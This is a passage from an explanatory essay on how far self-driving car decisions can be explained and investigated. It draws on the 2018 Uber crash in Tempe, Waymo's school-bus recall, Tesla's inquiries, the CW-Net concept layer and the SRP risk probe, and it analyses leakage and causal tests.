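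The driving network's behaviour can differ from the ethical formula because of how it is trained. During training, a program calculates collision probabilities and harm and turns them into a cost. For cars it uses the Munich group's prediction network, and for pedestrians and cyclists it uses their recorded paths with random noise added. The driving network never receives these predictions. Li and Okhrin suggest that it implicitly learns to anticipate other vehicles from their current positions and its memory. They infer this from its longer safety margins. But it might instead have learned simpler rules that keep the cost low in this kind of traffic, such as slowing near any junction.

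If a city decided that equality should count for more, the Munich group could edit w_E, and the new weight would take effect within a tenth of a second. Li and Okhrin would have to train and test a new network, because a larger weight in the cost doesn't guarantee a more equal distribution of risk. If the car hit someone, the Munich planner could supply the estimated risk to each person for the path it took and for every path it rejected, whereas EthicAR could supply a target position, a speed and a time.

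## What crash investigators could read: Tempe in 2018 and later inquiries

After a crash, an investigator works backwards from what the car did to what its software computed. This is possible only if the software produced readable intermediate results and the car saved them. Both were true in Tempe in 2018, when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The modified Volvo was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an Uber employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of accidents but doesn't assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the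 software's assessments of Herzberg at intervals as short as a tenth of a second.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its category. For example, the software normally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" category, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using its past positions.

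| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
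| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but whenever the software changed her category, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her moving sideways. When it kept a category long enough to build up a short history, it still assigned her the wrong goal. Vehicles and bicycles usually travel along lanes, so it predicted that she would too.

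At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision. Braking as hard as Uber's settings allowed would have stopped it in about 42 metres, but the software was predicting a clear road. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

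The software never classified Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle at night, as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalking. Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB describes a slightly narrower gap. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

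### A one-second delay

Uber's software was allowed to decelerate the car by at most 7 metres per second squared, and to build up braking at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Its settings defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator had a chance to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

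If a collision was still coming after the delay, the software checked whether braking within the limits could prevent it. If so, it braked up to the limits. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard to make a collision less severe, so if risk is probability times harm, the software used hard braking only to reduce the probability.

Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The worry was reasonable, since sudden braking can hurt passengers and cause a rear-end collision. Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents while its test cars were driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's figures don't show how many of these followed a false alarm.

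But the delay also shifted risk onto anyone who was actually in front of the car. Uber accepted that risk in exchange for fewer false alarms and relied on the operator to intervene, so the setting was an ethical choice as well as an engineering one.

The operator had been looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone, until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, and said that testing had been more dangerous because the car would not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

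Because the settings are written down, a reader can estimate how much each one mattered. The car travelled about 22 metres between the start of the emergency and the impact. If it had braked at the full 7 metres per second squared over that distance, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39. But under the build-up limit, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, so the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing the delay alone would have helped less than it seems. The larger failure was that the system took more than four seconds to recognise that she was in danger.

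Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated its system with 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

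After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's software was driving. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

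### Why the Tempe crash could be explained

The investigators had categories with ordinary names, a log of predicted paths and a description of the settings, so they didn't have to interpret neural network weights. Uber gave the NTSB many recordings from the trip and a playback of what the sensors had detected.

Herzberg becomes visible on the forward cameras about two seconds before impact, but the radar had detected her more than three seconds earlier. Video alone would have suggested that she came out of the dark too late for anyone to react. NTSB staff visited the site at night and found that visibility was considerably better than the dashboard video suggested. The Volvo's built-in modules recorded only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, and nothing about how its safety systems behaved, because those systems were off.

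Even Uber's log had gaps. A slight communication delay made it unclear whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the operator grabbed the wheel. The timeline also doesn't show what in the lidar data made the software switch the pedestrian's classification from "vehicle" to "other" and back again. Investigators didn't need to know this to find the dangerous design choice, which was to discard the evidence that she was moving when her classification changed. They could follow the process past the unexplained step because that step's output was a named category and the next step was written down.

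### Waymo and the school buses

In many US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety but doesn't approve driving software before companies deploy it. It opened an inquiry on 17 October because of media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

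In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA later asked Waymo for much of the same kind of information that had made the Tempe crash explainable. It wanted video of each incident, with the car's planned paths and the predicted movements of other road users shown alongside, and a brief explanation of each decision that led to a possible violation. If the video didn't make the behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. Waymo also had to say how often its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, what part remote staff played and what it had changed in the software since March 2020.

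Waymo gave a public explanation a week later, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which Waymo fixed here with a software update. Waymo's cars have features to keep them from blocking vehicles with priority, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

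Two aims conflict here, as in the choice between the puddle and the oncoming lane. Getting out of a bus's way is usually considerate, but in this case it meant driving past a place where children might be crossing. Waymo said its updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. It also said that the fault had caused no collisions and that it knew of 12 related citations.

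Engineers apparently diagnosed the fault quickly. The first event that Waymo attributes to it happened on 22 September, and the company decided on 30 October to send out a fix. If the diagnosis was right, using a learned system didn't stop Waymo from finding the cause. But outsiders can't check the diagnosis from the recall report. It doesn't specify whether the priority features are written code or learned behaviour, how the prediction method changed, or how the repair performed in Waymo's tests. A convincing check would be to replay the same encounters with only the priority features switched off and see whether the cars stayed where they were.

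### Whether the repair held

The update reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. Later that month, the Austin school district in Texas counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In its letter to Waymo, the district said five of them happened after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, so these five passes don't prove the repair failed.

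The district reported another pass on 1 December that is harder to dismiss in this way. According to a Reuters report copied by the AI Incident Database, the district took it as evidence that the changes hadn't solved the problem. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the total had reached 24 by mid-January.

In November, NHTSA asked whether Waymo had stopped, or planned to stop, driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the school district wanted. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company would not suspend service and believed its fixes were sufficient. Pickford, a district official, said in The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning." Cars in a fleet run the same software, so they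 will all keep making the same mistake until the company changes that software.

A remote assistant's wrong answer seems to have contributed to one of the passes after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No" just before the car moved and passed the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't give a probable cause.

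The recall report described a different fault. The August software made cars leave when it classed them as blocking a bus, whereas the January car needed help recognising that the bus's signals were on. Waymo also seems to have been working on recognition, since it said in a statement quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that it had gathered data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". So the recall could have fixed the reported fault and still left cars passing buses for another reason.

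In November 2026, NHTSA began a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The query will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the incidents after it. NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted happened after the update was complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

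Neither claim is enough to judge the repair. Most incidents could have come after the repair even if the rate had dropped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the repair is much longer. Calculating the rate requires both the number of incidents and the number of times the cars met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked for the second figure in 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Waymo's months without a citation include the summer holidays, and a car can pass a stopped bus without anyone issuing a ticket.

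### Tesla's red lights

Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies far more on a single network, though in customers' cars a driver has to supervise it. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor for its cameras and respond properly.

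NHTSA opened a second inquiry in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars. It had 58 reports of traffic violations with the system in use, including cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Several of the red-light reports came from one junction in Joppatowne, Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had since taken action there. The notice didn't describe the fault or the repair. Even if the cars now stop at that junction, Tesla may have corrected a general weakness or only its effect in that one place.

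A car that runs a red light may have failed to detect the light, assigned it to a different lane, or detected it correctly and driven on anyway. Each failure needs a different repair. Investigators could usually tell which one occurred from a log of named intermediate results. If the log contained only camera images and steering and braking commands, engineers would have to test the network afterwards to look for the answer. The probes that Elluswamy describes may let Tesla's engineers learn much more than the public can.

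Tesla has also kept plain-English accounts of crashes private. When NHTSA published crash reports from the company in 2025, it left out these accounts because Tesla had claimed them as confidential business information. A reader could learn from them without understanding neural networks.

### Opacity, secrecy and missing records

Public records from the Waymo and Tesla inquiries don't show that a network's opacity caused the difficulty. Waymo offered a cause for the original school-bus fault, and a remote assistant's mistake contributed to at least one later incident. The notices that opened the Tesla inquiries show that people reported dangerous behaviour, but not whether the company's engineers could explain it.

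To outsiders, secrecy can look the same as opacity. Under NHTSA's rules, a company that wants to protect business information submits a complete version of its answers and a redacted version for the public. NHTSA could therefore have a full explanation of why a car passed a school bus, while the school district whose children were on the bus sees that explanation redacted. Publishing it would end the secrecy but would not resolve opacity in Héder's sense.

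Even simple, readable software can be hard to investigate if nobody saves its intermediate results, such as the probabilities a planner used. If Uber had saved only the final steering and braking commands, investigators would have seen that the car barely slowed for a pedestrian. They could have found the one-second delay in the settings, but they wouldn't have known that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg and discarding her past positions.

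Engineers can rerun a network with fixed weights after a crash. If the car saved its raw sensor data, the exact software version and any state the network carried over from the preceding seconds, they can reproduce the decision and record any internal signal, including ones the car never logged. They can also remove the bus or the pedestrian from the scene and see whether the action changes. Saving this data takes much more storage than saving a list of categories, and the internal signals will still be unlabeled numbers unless someone has trained the network to label them or finds a way to interpret them afterwards.

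## A concept layer tested on a real self-driving car

Engineers can label some of a network's internal signals in advance by adding a layer and training its units to represent named situations. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built such a concept layer into a planner and tested it on a real car. They call the system the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. While the car drives, a display shows how strongly the layer registers situations such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described the system in a November 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published a revised version on 2 September 2026.

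Many explanations of neural networks are produced after the network acts, by a separate program or output, and need not match what caused the action. CW-Net makes the explanation part of the decision, because its planner has to compute its choice from the concept values. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, argues that this makes the explanations causally faithful, while explanations in ordinary sentences may be easy to understand but inaccurate. Tomov is a Motional engineer who helped develop CW-Net, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the design does support his argument.

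### Replacing a planner's last layer

CW-Net adapts an older design, the concept bottleneck model, in which one network estimates a list of named concepts from the input and a second predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include wing colour and beak shape. Someone has to choose the concepts and label the training examples with them. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2024) had already applied this design to driving, using human-defined concepts as the visual features for predicting control commands.

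Motional's original planner, DriveIRL, generates a set of candidate trajectories and scores each one by how closely it resembles human driving. The letters IRL stand for inverse reinforcement learning. Instead of using a reward that engineers specify, the training program starts from recordings of human driving and looks for a scoring function that ranks what the humans did above the alternatives. In a standard version of the method, the probability that a human would choose candidate i out of n is

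P(i) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

where sᵢ is the candidate's score. A candidate that scores 2 points more than another is about seven times as likely to be the human's choice. The score measures resemblance, so a careless manoeuvre that many drivers make can outscore a safer one that few of them use.

The network first condenses the scene x and a candidate trajectory τᵢ into a list of unlabelled numbers, zᵢ. Its last layer then turns that list into a score:

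zᵢ = f(x, τᵢ)
sᵢ = q(zᵢ)

CW-Net keeps f but replaces q with two new steps:

cᵢ = g(zᵢ)
sᵢ = h(cᵢ)

Here g is the concept classifier, which gives each concept a value between 0 and 1, and h computes the score using only those values. Kenny and colleagues kept f's weights fixed during training. They trained g on scenes with labelled concepts, and h so that the new planner would drive like the old one.

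As an invented example, suppose h subtracts 2 points for "close to cyclist" and 1 point for "close to oncoming vehicle", each multiplied by the concept's value.

| | Close to cyclist | Close to oncoming vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| Swinging out | 0.3 | 0.8 | −1.4 |

The car swings out because −1.4 is the higher score. If an engineer sets only the two cyclist values to zero, keeping the lane scores −0.1 and swinging out scores −0.8, so the car stays in its lane. The cyclist values therefore caused the car to swing out. This test would be harder to run on the original planner, because nobody knows which numbers in zᵢ to change.

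The result would apply only to the new planner, though. The original planner computed its score directly from zᵢ and may have relied on something none of the concepts describe, even when both planners choose the same trajectory.

### How accurate the concepts are

According to the preprint, the training data came from 80 hours of driving. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports 130 million examples for the published version. Both figures could describe the same data, since 130 million examples over 80 hours is about 450 a second, which is plausible if each candidate trajectory counts as an example. Otherwise, the researchers must have added a lot of data before publication.

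In the preprint, replacing the last layer changed the planner's driving metrics by less than 1%. Tomov also gives a difference of less than 1%, but says the comparison was with top autonomous driving algorithms. Matching the original planner shows only that CW-Net preserved that planner's driving, including its faults, and Tomov says the team used an earlier experimental planner with "notable gaps". A small average change could also hide a larger one in rare, dangerous moments.

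The concept classifier makes many more mistakes than the driving figure might suggest. Its average precision in the preprint is 23%, so when it marks a concept as present, it is right less than a quarter of the time. Its average recall is 77%, which means it catches about three quarters of the cases where the concept really is present. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

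Putting the two averages into this formula gives 0.35. Kenny and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.31, and the gap probably arises because they averaged the scores of individual concepts.

Precision is low partly because the concepts are rare. Suppose a concept is true in 100 of 10,000 scenes. A classifier with these average scores would find 77 of the 100 and raise about 258 false alarms. It would still be right about 97% of all scenes, because it correctly leaves the concept unmarked in most of them. But a driver who looks at the display when a concept lights up would find it wrong roughly three times out of four.

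MIT's and Motional's accounts of the published version don't include these scores. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the supplement to the *Nature* article also shows concept classification errors, so the problem seems to remain in the published version.

### Three unexpected stops

Kenny and colleagues ran CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi on a private track, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. When the car stopped unexpectedly, they could compare the driver's guesses about why with the concepts on the display.

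In one test, the car stopped beside parked cars, and the display gave the driver a reason in terms of concepts. This test doesn't support the claim of causal faithfulness, because it used a parallel variant of CW-Net, in which the concept classifier ran alongside the planner and had no effect on the planner's choice. The explanation may well have been right, but the design didn't guarantee it. The concept layer in that variant worked much like a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity.

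In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the cause, but when the researchers removed it, the car stopped again in the same place. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. Tomov describes this as the planner "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data.

The counterfactual test of removing the cone showed that the car didn't need it in order to stop, so a driver who thought the cone caused the stop would have predicted the next lap wrongly. The test doesn't confirm the stopped-vehicle explanation, however. The planner's unlabelled numbers may have contained something very like a stopped vehicle, or the classifier may have given that label to a different pattern. Setting the concept's value to zero and replaying the scene would show whether the value caused the stop,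 but not what the pattern was.

In the last test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the driver took this as a sign that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the cyclist concept stayed low on the display, and the driver noticed and became more careful. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen trajectories that would have led to a collision, and that a rule-based backup had stopped the car when it came too close.

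Accounts of the fault differ slightly. MIT News describes a model that wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. According to Tomov, the car detected the cyclist, but the planner didn't base its decisions on that. The Rundown's account is the most specific, saying that the perception system registered the cyclist but the experimental planner wasn't set up to receive cyclists as input.

That would also explain why the bicycle concept has a precision and an F1 score of 0.00 in the preprint. A classifier can't learn to recognise cyclists from zᵢ if the planner never receives any information about them. Anyone who saw those scores might have suspected the blind spot before the car met a cyclist.

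On the track, a low cyclist value could have meant that the planner had no information about the cyclist, or that it had the information and a poor classifier missed it. The driver couldn't tell which from the display. Becoming more careful was sensible in either case, but only the later analysis showed that the planner was at fault.

### Whether the display helped people

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 participants, because three stops with a safety driver can't show that the display helps people in general. They measured how much people agreed with a wrong explanation of the car's behaviour. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them.

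This difference is large, but it measures only part of what a driver needs. People who have just seen another explanation have an obvious reason to doubt the wrong one, and they may still be unable to predict what the car will do next after giving up a false belief.

The published version seems to address some of this. According to The Rundown, the *Nature* article reports an online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and a separate study that analysed responses from 99 people after attention checks. The larger study compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a better comparison than showing people nothing, because any extra information might make them pay more attention. People who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events.

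These participants watched recordings from Las Vegas, with no traffic to monitor and no brake to press. The Rundown reports that a person was driving the car in the recordings for the larger study. According to The Rundown's summary of the project page, the researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited number of situations. They also say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display would have to avoid distracting them.

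An explanation that takes two seconds to read is little use if the car will reach the cyclist in one. It can still help a driver who meets the same situation again, or an engineer who reviews the recording later. The cone and cyclist tests both allowed this kind of learning, because the car stopped repeatedly and the driver had time to compare the display with what happened. The studies don't show whether the display would prevent crashes.

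### What else a concept value can carry

CW-Net's score depends only on the concept values, but those values can also carry information about things other than the named concepts, which researchers call concept leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe it as a known problem with concept bottleneck models, even though these models are promising for high-risk uses.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows how leakage happens with handwritten digits. A first model learns two concepts, whether a digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. A second model then uses those two outputs to predict whether the digit is odd or even. For both a 2 and a 7, the correct answer to each concept question is no, so the answers can't help to tell them apart. But the first model outputs numbers rather than a plain no. It might give 0.03 and 0.01 for the 2, and 0.01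 and 0.02 for the 7 (these figures are invented). These small differences reflect the shape of the digit, and the second model learns to use them. Leakage also occurred when the concepts were random, and it grew as the researchers added more of them.

A concept's value can be accurate and still leak, meaning that it also carries information unrelated to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies pictures as showing a man or a woman and uses "young" as one of its concepts. The model improves its score for "male" by storing the name of a basketball team in the value for "young". Anyone who read that value as a measure of age would misunderstand the decision.

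*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives the idea an exact definition:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c is the set of yes-or-no concepts, ĉ is the set of values between 0 and 1, and H measures remaining uncertainty in bits. If c leaves two trajectories equally likely and ĉ determines which one is chosen, the leakage is 1 bit.

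CW-Net probably depends quite heavily on the decimal values of its concepts. Two candidate trajectories that differ by 20 centimetres will usually get the same yes-or-no answer for every concept. Since h has no input besides the concepts, it would have to score both trajectories the same if it received only those answers. The information that ranks them must therefore be in the decimals. Some of that information is legitimate, since a value of 0.74 for "close to cyclist" may reflect a closer pass than 0.71. But h would work just as well if the extra 0.03 reflected the curve of the road.

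The accuracy figures also suggest leakage. CW-Net drives almost exactly like the original planner, although its concepts are often wrong. If each value contained only the information its name describes, we would expect these errors to affect the driving more. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the errors may fall mostly on concepts that hardly affect the score, or on values close to the cut-off between yes and no.

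Leakage also weakens the test of setting a concept to zero. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that leakage makes models harder to interpret and to intervene on. If the cyclist value also contains information about the width of the road, an engineer who sets that value to zero removes the road information too. The car may then behave differently even if the cyclist did not affect its original choice.

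Researchers can measure this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* proposes sorting the concepts from least to most related to the answer, adding them one at a time, and comparing at each step how well the model's concept values and the correct labels predict the answer. If the model's values predict it better, they must contain information that the labels don't. The average advantage across the steps, after scaling, gives a score near 0 for no leakage and near 1 for severe leakage. For CW-Net, the answer to predict would be the planner's chosen trajectory.

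Rounding every value to yes or no would block most of the leakage, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck* describes models that do this. In a planner, rounding would leave many trajectories tied, so developers would need many more concepts or a separate rule for breaking ties. Either option would probably change the driving by more than 1%.

Tomov's claim of causal faithfulness is therefore true in a limited sense. In the main version of CW-Net, the values on the display determine the score, but the name beside a value may describe only part of what that value contributes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also treats bypasses, which let information reach the answer without passing through the concepts, as a source of leakage. CW-Net's main version has no bypass, but in the parallel variant from the parked-cars test, the whole decision bypassed the concepts.

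Even a concept layer without leakage would leave the first stage unexplained. It could show that the car stopped because the planner registered a stopped vehicle, but not why the planner registered one on an empty stretch of track. The Tempe investigators worked around a similar gap in Uber's log. Saved concept values from CW-Net would give investigators a similar starting point, as long as they knew how often each concept was wrong.

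### The missing cyclist and the missing weights

A learned planner reasons about the risk to a cyclist only if that risk affects the path it chooses. In the track test, the planner would have chosen the same path whether or not a cyclist was there. Watching the test wouldn't have revealed this, because the car stopped every time.

The backup protected the cyclist from a collision, but it acted only once the car was too close. Until then, the planner had set the car's speed and position as though the road were empty. In traffic, the cyclist would have had a car bearing down on them, and the passengers and anyone driving behind would have had to cope with sudden braking. A planner that accounted for the cyclist could have slowed gently several seconds earlier.

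The concept layer could expose this gap because someone had included a concept for cyclists. If the list had no concept for a person in a wheelchair, the display could not have shown the driver a low value for it. Choosing the concepts is therefore also an ethical decision, as is deciding how near counts as "close".

None of the concepts represents how much one person's risk counts against another's. In the invented example, the weights of 2 and 1 don't show that a cyclist matters twice as much as someone in an oncoming vehicle. The value of 0.9 for "close to cyclist" is how strongly the classifier registers closeness, not the probability of a collision or the harm it would do. A car passing at 60 km/h could get the same value as one passing at 20. The weight would also reflect how human drivers behave around cyclists, because h learns to reproduce a score based on human driving.

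Developers could combine the two approaches by training the layer to estimate the risk to each person instead of naming situations. The weights in h would then be comparable to those in the Munich planner, where w_E has a stated meaning. Developers would need far more accurate estimates than CW-Net's concepts provide, and they would have to show that the risk values didn't leak other information. If the value for a cyclist's risk also contained information about how late the car was running, its weight would again mix the cyclist's protection with the car's lateness.

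## Reading risk from a network's internal activity

Most driving networks have no concept layer, so researchers must work out what a network represents from the unlabelled numbers it computes while driving. They can train a probe to read one chosen quantity from those numbers without changing the network. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Structured Representation Probe (SRP), which warns when a driving policy is about to crash or break a traffic rule.

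### How the probe scores danger

SRP is used on policies that organise their internal activity into separate lists of numbers. Some lists represent other road users (actors), some the car's own motion and plan (ego), and some lanes, junctions and stop lines (map). Liang and colleagues freeze each policy's weights and record the lists while the policy drives in a simulator.

SRP gives each list x a score:

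ℓ = w · x + b

The score for a list x is a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant b. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible lists, and a list scores higher the further it lies in that direction. SRP learns one direction for actors, one for the car itself and one for the map.

A busy junction may produce many lists, of which only one matters. An average would bury that one, and a plain sum would make any crowded scene look dangerous. SRP instead combines the scores with a formula called log-mean-exp:

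g = τ · log( (1/N) · Σ e^(ℓₙ/τ) )

N is the number of lists, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Liang and colleagues set τ to 1. Suppose one list scores 4 and nine others score −2. The average of all ten is −1.4, but the formula gives 1.7. SRP then converts g to a value between 0 and 1 with r = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), which turns 1.7 into 0.85 and would turn the average into 0.20. SRP raises an alarm when r reaches a threshold.

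SRP learns its directions from the policy's own failures, which include collisions, running a red light or stop sign, and leaving the route. A moment counts as dangerous if a failure follows within two seconds. SRP is also trained to distinguish collisions with moving road users, collisions with static objects, and rule violations. But the alarm uses one score for all of them. Unlike a measure of risk as probability times harm, this score counts running a stop sign on an empty road as much as hitting a pedestrian.

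### What the probe caught

Liang and colleagues used 220 simulated routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark. They trained the probe on 132, chose its settings on 44 and tested it on the remaining 44. They did this for three driving policies, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD. They also compared SRP with three monitors that rely on a policy's outputs, such as its planned path. The table shows the best of those monitors on each measure.

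| Policy | ROC-AUC, best other monitor | ROC-AUC, SRP | Event recall, best other monitor | Event recall, SRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.715 | 0.833 | 0.505 | 0.497 |
| UniAD | 0.751 | 0.868 | 0.573 | 0.725 |
| VAD | 0.810 | 0.853 | 0.739 | 0.713 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random moment from the two seconds before a failure higher than a random moment from the rest of the driving. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. For DriveTransformer, SRP ranks the pair correctly 83% of the time. The best other monitor, which detects sudden changes in the car's plans and controls, does so about 72% of the time.

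Event recall is the share of failures preceded by at least one alarm within two seconds. It depends on the alarm threshold, which Liang and colleagues set so that false alarms cover at most 5% of the other moments, or about three seconds in every minute of uneventful driving. SRP raised an alarm before 49.7% of DriveTransformer's failures, and the older monitor did so before 50.5%. Only the first failure on each route counts, so there were at most 44, and the difference between the monitors is less than one failure.

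SRP mostly adds alarms to failures that a monitor would catch anyway, so it can rank moments much better without catching more failures. It flagged 30% of the moments before a failure, while the other monitor flagged 14.5%. A passenger would gain little from the extra alarms, since half of DriveTransformer's failures still came without a warning. SRP's warnings came about 1.4 seconds before the failure.

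The results held up fairly well on two sets of new routes. With thresholds fixed in advance, the false alarm rate stayed between 2.7% and 6.4%, and event recall ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. All of these tests took place in simulation.

### Information, use and moral weight

SRP's results are good evidence that the network contains information that predicts a failure. It would take more evidence to show that the network uses this information to choose a path, and more still to show that it gives danger to a person a certain weight against a delay or against danger to someone else. People who ask about a car's ethics mostly want to know about that weight, which a probe can't reveal.

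Suppose a policy's internal activity includes two numbers, one for the gap to the car ahead and one for the closeness of a cyclist, and its later layers calculate braking from the gap alone. A probe could read the cyclist's closeness perfectly, yet the car would never brake for a cyclist. Real networks can easily end up with information that they don't use for driving. Developers often train them to detect objects as well as to drive, and training on detection alone can lead a network to represent the cyclist.

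SRP's training data makes it especially hard to infer whether a policy uses the warning signal in its network. Every dangerous moment in the data comes from a run in which the policy went on to crash or break a rule, so the policy didn't respond well enough to whatever signal was there. If a policy had used the signal perfectly, SRP would have had no failures to learn from.

Even the claim about information needs a check, because a probe with enough adjustable numbers can find patterns in almost anything. Researchers who study language models check for this with control tasks, in which they train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does almost as well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Liang and colleagues cite this work but report no control task. SRP has only 800 to 2,300 adjustable numbers and still works on new routes, so it probably hasn't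 just memorised its training data.

It is less clear what SRP detects. On the new routes, deleting the lists about the car itself cut event recall for DriveTransformer from 0.68 to 0.41, while deleting the lists about other road users cut it only to 0.63. When Liang and colleagues retrained the probe without the lists about other road users, it caught slightly more failures on the original test routes than the full version. The car's own lists may have absorbed some information about other people. But the signal could also have more to do with the plan going wrong than with a pedestrian being in danger.

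### Changing the signal to see whether the car responds

To find out whether a network uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal while the network runs. With SRP, they could take the list for one pedestrian and remove the part that lies along the risk direction:

x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) · w

After this change, w · x′ is zero and everything at right angles to w stays the same. If the car would have slowed for the pedestrian and now doesn't, the network was probably using that part of the list. Researchers could also add to the signal on an empty road and see whether the car brakes. In both tests they would need to make an equally large change in a random direction for comparison, since any disturbance might upset the driving. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that claims about causes require interventions, which they leave for later work.

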